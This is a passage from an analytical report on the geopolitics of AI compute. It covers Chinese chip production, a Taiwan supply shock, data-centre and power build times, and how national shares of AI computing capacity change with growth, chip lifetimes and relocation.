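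The estimates of Huawei's share of computing power have held up better, because the chips it added are weak. But they also depend heavily on export controls on memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output instead of 4 percent. If their estimate of SMIC's capacity is right, the ban on selling memory is holding back more Chinese computing power in 2026 than the limits on lithography machines.

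### Newer evidence on Chinese tools

China's chip production after 2030 depends partly on machines that bond layers of circuits together, which export controls mostly don't cover. Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27 percent of its sales to China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

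Huawei is starting with a folded phone chip in 2026, which it reports has 54 percent higher transistor density and uses 41 percent less power. Folding large AI chips will be much harder. Epoch AI calculates that if 12 percent of large dies work, only about 1 percent of random pairs will have two working dies, so Huawei would have to test dies before bonding them or greatly improve its yields. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend chip for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made with a much finer manufacturing process.

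China is also working on its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to go from its first prototypes to machines that a fab could run around the clock. Even on the official schedule, China would get its first EUV chips six years after the October 2022 export controls.

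It's harder to say whether the controls themselves brought these efforts forward. Hale (2026) reports in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* that one study concluded they did.

Huawei has filled a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips, which gives some physical evidence of China's progress. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site can't show how many chips Huawei makes, but this one is consistent with the low estimates.

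### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

A war or blockade would be a much harsher test, because every country would try to replace the same factories at once. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most complex processors, according to ITIF (2025), an American think tank. ITIF also cites a US International Trade Commission working paper's estimate that a major disruption would raise US prices for these chips by 59 percent.

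In Daniel Carey's October 2026 model, summarised on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China is 2.7 times as exposed to such a shock as the United States. The model traces chips through input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Suppose a carmaker buys $1,000 of chips for each car, plus brakes that contain another $200 of chips. The tables count all $1,200, whereas the carmaker's own accounts show only the $1,000 it spent on chips directly. Because China assembles a large share of the world's electronics, much more of its output contains chips.

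In other models, too, China's GDP falls by a larger percentage than America's. In one from Insurance Journal (2026), a war over Taiwan reduces Chinese GDP by 11 percent in the first year and American GDP by 6.6 percent. These figures include the effects of the war as well as the loss of chips, so their ratio isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

A standard input–output table assumes that each industry keeps using the same inputs in the same proportions. That makes it a reasonable guide to the first months of a shortage, when nobody can build a substitute, but it doesn't show how long replacement takes. If a new fab takes three to five years to build, as the fab projects suggest, most of the losses would last for years, and a first-year figure would greatly understate the total. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded in 2023 that there were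 generally no good responses to a shortage, because nobody had built alternative fabs beforehand.

When sales of AI chips are growing, each year of lost production removes more computing power than the year before. Suppose all production of AI chips stopped for three years, and call the computing power sold in the last normal year one unit. If sales would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the three lost years would have added 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, about 24 in all. Everything sold before the stop adds up to only about 1.7 units. The world would have 6 or 7 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, even if no old chip wore out.

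Assuming a total stop is too pessimistic now that TSMC produces in Arizona. By the earlier calculation, the first fab there could make the silicon for several million Blackwell-class processors a year if AI companies outbid Apple for its capacity, and Korea would still supply memory unless the fighting spread. Packaging would be the obstacle. TSMC took about a year to ease the last packaging shortage with its Taiwanese plants intact, so rebuilding packaging capacity without them would probably take longer, though perhaps less time than building a new fab. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to hold around 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity once all the fabs announced by 2025 are complete. The Semiconductor Industry Association has projected that by 2032 the United States will have almost 30 percent of world capacity below 10 nanometres and China will have 2 percent (Taipei Times,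 2025).

A disruption in Taiwan might also reverse Nvidia's lead over Huawei in chip output, even though China's economy as a whole has more to lose. Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, while Huawei increasingly uses SMIC. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less, since an enemy could hardly stop it without bombing the fabs. That may be too confident, because those fabs are full of Dutch, Japanese and American machines that need foreign spare parts and service. But if SMIC could keep them running, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents a year would no longer be negligible next to what Nvidia could get packaged outside Taiwan.

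## How long it takes to build data centres in another country

A developer with enough chips still needs a building with power to run them. Reported times to provide one range from 122 days to six years, compared with three to five years for a new chip factory. Much of the variation in the data centre times comes from measuring between different start and end points.

### What each estimate counts

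Epoch AI records three dates for each large American site. The first is the start of construction, when satellite images or permits first show workers clearing land. The second is first operation, which Epoch AI dates using documents or images that indicate a finished, working building. By default it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for crews to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network, and longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. The third is when the whole site, including cooling, can draw one gigawatt.

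The power estimates come mostly from counting and measuring cooling equipment. The real cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, but in the cases Epoch AI could check against other information, the error was a factor of 1.5 or less. Cooling equipment also arrives late. At Huawei's Horinger site, builders cleared three zones at once in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and only the cooling equipment later indicated that two of them were for AI. An observer using satellites may therefore spot a site early but learn its purpose much later.

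Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power for a 100-megawatt site. They count from the project's announcement if they can, and otherwise from the start of construction, until the site first operates. They assume that filling the site takes another year.

| Country | Months to first operation | Conditions there |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 (before the war) | Officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first |
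| United States | 24 | 18 with on-site power, 30 with a grid connection |
| United Kingdom | 34 | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 | More than half of recent grid upgrades ran late |
| Germany | 42 | One of Europe's most congested grids |

These estimates involve a lot of judgement, as the American one shows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that, among twenty sites in Epoch AI's data, those with on-site power took 13 months on average and those on the grid took 25. They then added five months to each figure, because grid queues have lengthened and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. The average of the two results is 24 months, although few projects are likely to take exactly that long.

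That five-month adjustment is more than twice the gap between the United States and the UAE, so the estimates can't reliably show which is faster. The American figure also uses Epoch AI's start dates, which usually mark the clearing of land, while the figures for other countries start from the announcement where possible. This may make American projects look somewhat quicker than they are. The eighteen-month gap between the United States and Germany is probably too large to be explained by these problems alone.

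Both methods leave out the time a developer spends finding land and getting planning permission, so they can miss most of a delay. Companies rarely disclose how long this work takes and often pay someone else to do it. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for up to five large AI data centres. A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals and nobody had started building, so neither method would have counted any of that year.

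Some of the projected dates behind Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for reaching one gigawatt have since slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass one gigawatt in January 2026 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to do so in July. New Carlisle passed it in March, according to the energy research firm Cleanview. Abilene probably did so around the start of November. Delays of two and four months are modest for projects of this size, but they suggest treating the shortest projected times with some caution.

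### Where the time goes

Most of the delay comes from waiting for an electricity connection. Before a utility connects a large customer, it usually studies whether the grid can serve the new load when demand peaks, and the customer may then have to wait for upgrades. In Northern Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centres, the wait for a connection grew from two years in 2022 to as much as seven in 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The largest utility in Ohio stopped taking connection requests.

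New power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. In 2024, American projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval, then took another 35 months to start operating. The second stage took only 11 months for projects completed in 2007.

Some of this waiting is due more to rules than to a lack of power lines. Developers file speculative or duplicate connection requests, and industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear when utilities ask for money. Texas lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are complete and reduces their output when lines are overloaded. Projects there connect in two to three years, while those elsewhere in the country typically take five to seven. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres could cut their demand 1 percent of the time, existing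 American and European grids could support about 110 gigawatts more data-centre capacity.

Developers who have approval to build still need transformers. The usual wait for one in North America was a year before the pandemic and has since more than doubled. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, skilled workers are scarce, and many critical parts come from China.

Sites far from cities may also need new transmission lines. In India a typical line between states takes 30 to 36 months, and disputes over land can add years. A South Korean line from the east coast to the Seoul area is eight years behind its original date of 2019. The United States built an average of 2,000 miles of new lines a year from 2012 to 2016, but 700 a year from 2017 to 2021.

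Gas turbines are also scarce, both for utilities and for developers who want their own power plants. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient type that grid power plants use. The three leading manufacturers don't plan to expand much because they are wary after a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s.

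These accounts attribute less of the delay to labour, although the largest sites need many workers. Abilene had about 3,000 people on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and crews worked around the clock. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that even the United States could run short of skilled data-centre engineers.

Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's partners plan a small one, and resistance to a much larger site in Michigan. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centre development.

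A company that builds in another country can escape only the local delays, which come from queues, planning rules and opposition from neighbours. It will still face the turbine shortage, because developers in Finland or India order from many of the same manufacturers as those in Ohio.

### On-site power

A developer can skip the grid queue by installing gas turbines or large piston engines next to the data centre. By the estimates above, this cuts the wait in the United States from 30 months to 18. In 2024 IFP, an American think tank, argued that on-site gas was the most viable way to build five-gigawatt clusters in the country within five years. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites use it.

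Powering data centres with their own gas plants worked quickly at first. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene data centre for OpenAI, applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant in 2024 and received it six days later. It avoided the wait for combined-cycle turbines by buying turbines derived from aircraft engines. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in Tennessee in 122 days. It used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the xAI case too unusual to generalise from.

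Generating power on site gets harder as data centres grow. A data centre without a grid connection has no backup supply, so its owner has to buy spare generators and often batteries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site generation works well for a few hundred megawatts, but contractors have little experience of running a gigawatt this way. Cleanview cites reports that the Abilene site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

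Building gas plants for a data centre also costs more. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. An ordinary data centre building with power costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. A developer may still pay the difference because an earlier start is worth so much.

Gas plants also need fuel and permits, and getting these causes the kind of delay the plants were meant to avoid. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline to a Stargate site that plans 2.45 gigawatts of on-site generation. In New Jersey a developer has secured 400 megawatts of ship engines to power a data centre for Microsoft, but has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for them.

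Amazon's New Carlisle site, the first to reach a gigawatt, ran on grid power. When it passed that mark in March 2026, it had about five times the capacity of Abilene, where construction had begun at around the same time. This suggests that on-site power is not always the quickest route at this scale, but it is only one comparison, and Amazon had found a utility that could supply a gigawatt. Many regions have no such utility.

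In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that five of OpenAI's later sites would all be complete in the last quarter of 2028, although some used gas and others the grid, and some had started in mid-2025 and others in early 2026. The shared date probably reflects the programme's overall deadline more than conditions at each site, so these sites don't yet help to settle the matter.

### Fast and slow sites

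Phillips-Robins and colleagues illustrate the range of build times with two projects. OpenAI had the first phase of Abilene running in thirteen months, while Colt, a data-centre company backed by Fidelity Investments, took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai. The gap is much smaller when both projects are timed the same way.

| Site | Start | First building running | Capacity since then |
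|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Land clearing, May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | 824 MW by November 2026 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Land clearing, October 2023 | June 2025 (20 months) | 170 MW by August 2026 |
| Colt, Mumbai | Ground-breaking announced, 2020 | July 2023 (about 3 years) | Still 4 MW in March 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Announced May 2025 | Still under construction in mid-November 2026 | 1,000 MW expected in early 2028 |

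The capacities are for servers alone, without cooling. Oracle was delivering the first racks of chips to Abilene thirteen months after the land was cleared, which may be where the shorter figure comes from. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* judges that the first building was fully running after sixteen months. Cleanview counts twelve months because it starts from when the walls began to go up.

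All three figures leave out some of the preparation. A 200-megawatt substation was on the site by 2022, two years before Crusoe's crews arrived. According to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, another company, Lancium, had found the land and was responsible for the power infrastructure. Epoch AI thinks the substation, expanded in 2024, could power both of the first two buildings. Only five of the ten gas turbines planned for the site's first power plant were in place when the first building opened. So the record speed of Abilene's first phase probably depended at least as much on an existing grid connection as on Crusoe's gas plant. A developer starting on an empty field in another country couldn't count on having such a connection.

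Later buildings took longer than planned. Crusoe began the third and fourth in March 2025 and meant to finish within a year. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI first assumed they were running by 1 April 2026, then moved the date to late May after an Oracle post implied that only two buildings were working. Cleanview reported that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June. Oracle confirmed in September that six of the eight buildings were ready, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two followed by November. The whole site therefore took about 29 months.

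The six-year figure for Mumbai starts from Colt's purchase of the land. Colt DCS's *Mumbai Data Centre Construction Timeline* dates the announcement of the ground-breaking to 2020 and the launch of the first phase to 2023, a period that overlapped with the pandemic. Measured from that announcement, the first phase took roughly twice as long as Abilene's first building, rather than the more than four times implied by the six-year figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves count the project at about three and a half years in their estimate of Indian build times.

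The site that opened was also small, with only 4 megawatts running in March 2026 out of 22 planned for the first phase and 142 for the whole campus, according to *Data Center Holdings India LLP* (2026) by the Indian credit-rating agency ICRA. Eighty-two percent of the first phase was still unleased, and the owners were delaying most of the remaining electrical and mechanical work until they signed more customers.

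Mumbai is therefore weak evidence of how fast anyone could build in India, because a developer with chips on order would not wait for tenants. Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai were the main basis for the estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India, so that estimate may include time a landlord spent waiting for tenants.

The Abu Dhabi project is closer to what a large developer could do abroad with government support. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that the project's first 200 megawatts were on schedule to open in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* forecasts the full gigawatt for early 2028, nearly three years after the announcement. On that schedule, the project would take somewhat longer than Abilene, even though the government can order utilities to give it priority.

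### Horinger and the shortage of chips

Few countries have enough electricity to take over a large part of America's AI capacity. American AI data centres may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. According to Epoch AI, 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of American power generation and 2.5 percent of China's, but 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. The Gulf states' combined generation was just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 91 gigawatts, so supplying 30 gigawatts would take a third of it. Any of these countries could still host a few very large sites.

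Horinger is small by American standards, even though China has the electricity and its government can override local objections and speed up permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but that figure is already slightly out of date. During November 2026, Epoch AI raised its figure for the server power at Colossus 2 from 946 megawatts to 1,246 megawatts, an increase larger than Horinger's total server power. On the new figures, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 5.5 percent of the 1.475 million at Colossus 2.

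Horinger is less far behind in power, with 170 megawatts for servers, or 14 percent as much as Colossus 2. Each megawatt at the American site supports about two and a half times as much computing, because Huawei's chips do less with the same electricity. Even if China had as many chips, it would need far more power and more buildings to match American capacity.

It's less clear that a lack of chips explains the size of the site. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are occupied, but that figure was reported for the whole surrounding district, and some empty racks are normal. Huawei also built more slowly than the developers at Abilene. It had three AI buildings running 34 months after clearing the land, while Abilene had all eight running after 29 months. Huawei may have seen little reason to hurry when it had so few chips to install, but satellite images don't show whether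 it could have built faster.

Comparing the chips and electricity a larger site would need gives stronger evidence. A building that Epoch AI expects to open at Horinger in early 2028 has room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. At the power Epoch AI assumes for that building, a gigawatt of servers would need more than half a million of these chips. That is over a third of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, but running the servers would take less than 0.1% of China's electricity.

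DeepSeek faces the same limit. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, a project that aims for gigawatt-scale power. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 of them would add roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them.

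Chip supply may also slow projects in countries that are allowed to buy American chips. Reported export agreements would let the companies behind Stargate UAE acquire about 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. The Abilene site in Texas holds about 400,000, so at that rate an identical site in Abu Dhabi would take four years to fill, compared with the 29 months it took to build Abilene. Newer chips will shorten that time because each does more computing, and Epoch AI's projection of a full gigawatt by early 2028 accounts for chip supply.

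## How fast national shares change when nothing is moved

A country's share of the world's AI computing capacity can change quickly, even though fabs and data centres take years to build. Most of that capacity is so new that a country's share depends mainly on where companies put their latest chips, and the location of older chips soon matters little.

### A formula for next year's share

Four numbers determine a country's share a year from now:

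- s, its share of the present stock
- r, the fraction of the present stock that owners retire during the year
- g, the world stock at the end of the year divided by the stock at the start
- a, the country's share of the capacity installed during the year

Set the present world stock at 1. After retirements, the world has 1 − r left and the country has (1 − r)s. To end the year with g, the world has to install g − 1 + r, and the country gets a fraction a of that. Dividing the country's total by the world's gives

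next year's share = [(1 − r)s + a(g − 1 + r)] / g.

In the table, a country starts with 75 of the world's 100 units and gets half of all new capacity.

| | Stock triples, no retirement | Stock grows 20 percent, 20 percent retired |
|---|---|---|
| Old stock still running | 100, of which 75 in the country | 80, of which 60 in the country |
| New capacity | 200, of which 100 in the country | 40, of which 20 in the country |
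| Stock at the end of the year | 300, of which 175 in the country | 120, of which 80 in the country |
| The country's share | 58 percent | 67 percent |

When the stock triples, the country's share falls by 17 percentage points even though none of its chips move or wear out. Its own capacity more than doubles, so a government that counted only the hardware on its territory wouldn't notice that its share had fallen. If owners also retired a fifth of the old chips that year, the share would fall only slightly further, to 57 percent. In the slow-growing world, growth and retirement each lower the share by about 4 points. At growth rates close to recent ones, growth changes national shares much more than retirement does.

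The formula can also take the form

next year's share = a + (s − a)(1 − r)/g.

The term s − a is the gap between the country's share of the old stock and its share of new installations. If the stock triples in a year, that gap shrinks by two-thirds. If there is no gap, growth doesn't change the country's share, so a country with three-quarters of the stock will keep that share as long as it gets three-quarters of the new chips. Slow construction can therefore still hold national shares steady, because it limits where new chips can go.

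This assumes that chips retire at the same rate everywhere. A country under export controls would probably run its old chips longer, since it can't easily replace them, and that would slow its decline a little.

### How fast the stock is growing

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 surged (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that includes the 2023 surge, so it is probably too high as a guide to the next few years.

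Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the previous year. That fits the sales trend. If companies buy 2.5 times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, the total will rise from 20 million to about 53 million H100-equivalents, or 2.7-fold. At 2.6-fold growth, the share held by the country in the example would fall from 75 to 60 percent in a year.

Growth is faster by a measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would bring the same country down to 55 percent.

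These rates may not last. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the signs of this were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Even if sales stayed at their 2026 level, the stock would grow by about 63 percent in 2027 and 38 percent in 2028, assuming no chips were retired.

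Epoch AI counts a chip when the vendor records the sale, which may be months before the chip runs in a data centre. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The remaining fifth to two-fifths of the capacity was still in server factories, warehouses or unfinished data halls, and its owners could have sent some of it to a different country.

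### National shares from 2021 to 2025

Past data show how quickly shares can change. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) totals the reported capacity of AI supercomputers in each country, using a list from Epoch AI. The shares below are calculated from those totals.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31 percent | 48 percent |
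| May 2022 | 58 percent | 25 percent |
| December 2022 | 49 percent | 30 percent |
| December 2023 | 66 percent | 14 percent |
| August 2024 | 50 percent | 28 percent |
| November 2024 | 64 percent | 21 percent |
| July 2025 | 69 percent | 18 percent |

China's recorded capacity didn't fall between any two of these dates. From December 2022 to July 2025 it grew nearly eightfold, but its share dropped from 30 to 18 percent because American capacity grew almost nineteenfold. The European Union's capacity grew fivefold and its share fell from 11 to 4 percent. China's share fell most steeply between April 2021 and May 2022, before the United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022.

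The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and a few very large clusters can swing the totals. More than half of the American gain up to May 2022 came in that month alone. The American share fell to 50 percent in August 2024 and returned to 64 percent three months later, probably also because of when individual sites opened. Chinese companies disclose little, so the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese totals as lower bounds. Still, the change from the end of 2022 to mid-2025 is large and agrees with other data.

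The Federal Reserve also adds up the computing capacity of planned clusters outside China. Under those plans, the United States would have about 86 percent of that capacity at the end of 2025 and 85 percent at the end of 2027, but only 54 percent by 2030. Nearly all of the decline comes from projects due in 2028 or later, many of which may never open.

### Whether chips last three years or six

Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about accounting. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight.

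Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, and the three largest cloud companies later all used six, according to theCUBE Research. In February 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers to five years because AI was developing quickly, and took a $920 million charge, as Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) reports. The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* similarly puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. Managers forecast the lives used in company accounts and benefit from long ones, so these forecasts are weak evidence of how long chips really run.

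Failure data support longer estimates of chip life. According to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), the 9 percent annual failure rate that critics often cite comes from a misreading of Meta's figures. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors or memory stopped the run 220 times in 54 days. That is about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips, but most memory errors need only a restart. On Delta, an American academic cluster, engineers replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only six replacements. But even if 3 percent failed each year, more than four-fifths of the chips would still work after six years.

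Cloud companies also rent out chips for many years. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after nine years, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon Web Services claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. A model's final shutdown date doesn't show how many of the original chips were still running by then, so their average life may have been a good deal shorter.

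Owners probably retire most chips because newer ones make them uneconomic. An owner should keep an old chip only while its rent covers its electricity and the value of the data-center space it occupies. Rental prices are therefore a better guide than company accounts to whether old chips are still worth running. By May 2026, hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI attributed the tight supply largely to OpenAI's and Anthropic's demand for more compute. CNAS (2026) also says chip manufacturing increasingly limits the build-out.

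Operators can also switch old chips to less demanding work. The research firm Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), argues that answering users' requests often doesn't need the latest hardware and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes the computer scientist David Bader's estimate that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months and for answering requests for another five years. A chip reused in this way still counts towards its country's capacity.

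For the chips in use in 2026, six years looks more plausible than three. A fall in demand or a shortage of power could change that. When power is short, an owner with a limited grid connection may replace a working chip with one that does more with the same electricity.

For national shares, the difference is small as long as growth is fast. A three-year life doesn't mean that a third of the stock retires every year, because few chips in a fast-growing stock are that old. If the stock has grown steadily by a factor g each year and every chip lasts exactly L years, the fraction that retires in a year is

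r = (g − 1)/(g^L − 1).

The next table applies this to the country that starts with 75 percent and gets half of new capacity.

| Growth of the stock in a year | Share if chips last 3 years | Share if chips last 6 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 57.7 percent | 58.3 percent | 0.6 points |
| 2.6-fold | 58.7 percent | 59.6 percent | 0.9 points |
| 20 percent | 65.1 percent | 68.7 percent | 3.6 points |
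| None | 66.7 percent | 70.8 percent | 4.2 points |

At current growth, which side is right about accounting lives changes the country's share by less than one point, though the dispute involves very large sums for shareholders. Chip lifetimes would matter more after a boom. On the sales trend above, chips bought in 2026 will make up about three-fifths of the stock at the end of that year. Companies would have to replace those chips around 2029 if the chips last three years, or around 2032 if they last six, and could then put a large part of the world's capacity in a different country.

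### Shares by location and by owner

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a dataset that estimates where AI chips end up. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records can help trace them to other countries. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes itself. By this estimate, 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share of new capacity was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 percent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

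The same report puts China's share at about 18 percent if every chip counts equally. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. But measuring in H100-equivalents probably understates Chinese capacity for some purposes. China likely bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20's large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

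An estimate that relied on a single customs category could be badly wrong. In one category of computer equipment, the United States recorded imports from Taiwan in July 2025 worth more than twice the exports to the United States that Taiwan recorded, according to figures compared by the Federal Reserve. Across the three categories most relevant to AI, the two countries' totals differed by only 3 percent. The two customs services apparently put many of the same goods into different categories.

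Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025 and that Google alone owned about a quarter. It also estimates that the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
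| Location, capacity added since 2022 | 72 percent | About 10 percent |
| Location, reported clusters in July 2025 | 69 percent | 18 percent |
| Owner, end of 2025 | 71 percent for five companies alone | Just over 5 percent |

The American shares by location and by ownership are similar partly by coincidence. The ownership figure counts only the five largest American companies, so the full American-owned share must be higher. The figure also includes data centres those companies have built abroad, which count towards other countries' shares by location.

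China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership, and foreign-owned data centres probably explain little of that gap. The ownership estimate includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips for China, so it leaves out chips from smaller Chinese designers. It also excludes smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total compute, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The import data are also more recent. It isn't clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

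The company that owns chips may not be the one using them. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so it counts most of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 under firms such as Microsoft and Oracle. A government may also back a project without owning it. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI.

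Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found the same mismatch across the wider industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the report's map of the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to establish government control.

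The import figures also give realistic values for the formula. If the United States keeps getting 78 percent of new capacity and the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, its share will rise from 72 to about 76 percent. For its share to fall below half in that time, about 64 percent of new capacity would have to go to other countries. Those countries would need to install roughly as much in one year as the whole world has now, and have powered halls ready for it. That is close to impossible, given how long data centres take to build. If half of new capacity went abroad, the American share would fall to 58 percent in one year and 53 percent in two, but other countries would still have to nearly quadruple their capacity in the first year.

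### Moving chips that already run

There is little public record of anyone moving a large working AI cluster to another country. The best-known relocation of installed computing hardware followed China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, when miners shipped many machines to Kazakhstan, the United States and elsewhere. They had an unusually strong reason to move, because the alternative was to shut down. Mining machines are also self-contained and need little more than electricity and a basic internet connection.

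An owner with spare AI chips can usually find another user without moving them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal, which also includes part of Colossus 2, is worth up to $15 billion a year. The chips stayed in Tennessee, so neither company lost months of use moving them.

The newest systems are harder to move than older ones. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and is air-cooled, so many existing data halls can take it. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 processors with thousands of copper cables in a single liquid-cooled rack, which weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws around 120 kilowatts. To move one, engineers have to drain the coolant, protect the connections and retest the whole rack on arrival. The new site needs a strong enough floor, liquid cooling and a very large power supply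 for each rack. Splitting the rack would waste much of its value, since its processors are designed to work as one machine.

These difficulties also affect resale. In Vincent (2026), *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles used electronics, argues that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before they first install it.

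At current growth rates, even a very large relocation would change national shares only modestly. Suppose the world stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, American owners shipped a million of them abroad, and the stock then grew 2.6-fold over the year. The move would lower the American share at the end of the year by about 2 percentage points. Sending 3 percent of that year's new chips to other countries instead of the United States would have the same effect without anyone having to switch off a working machine.

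## Chips used from abroad and chips smuggled

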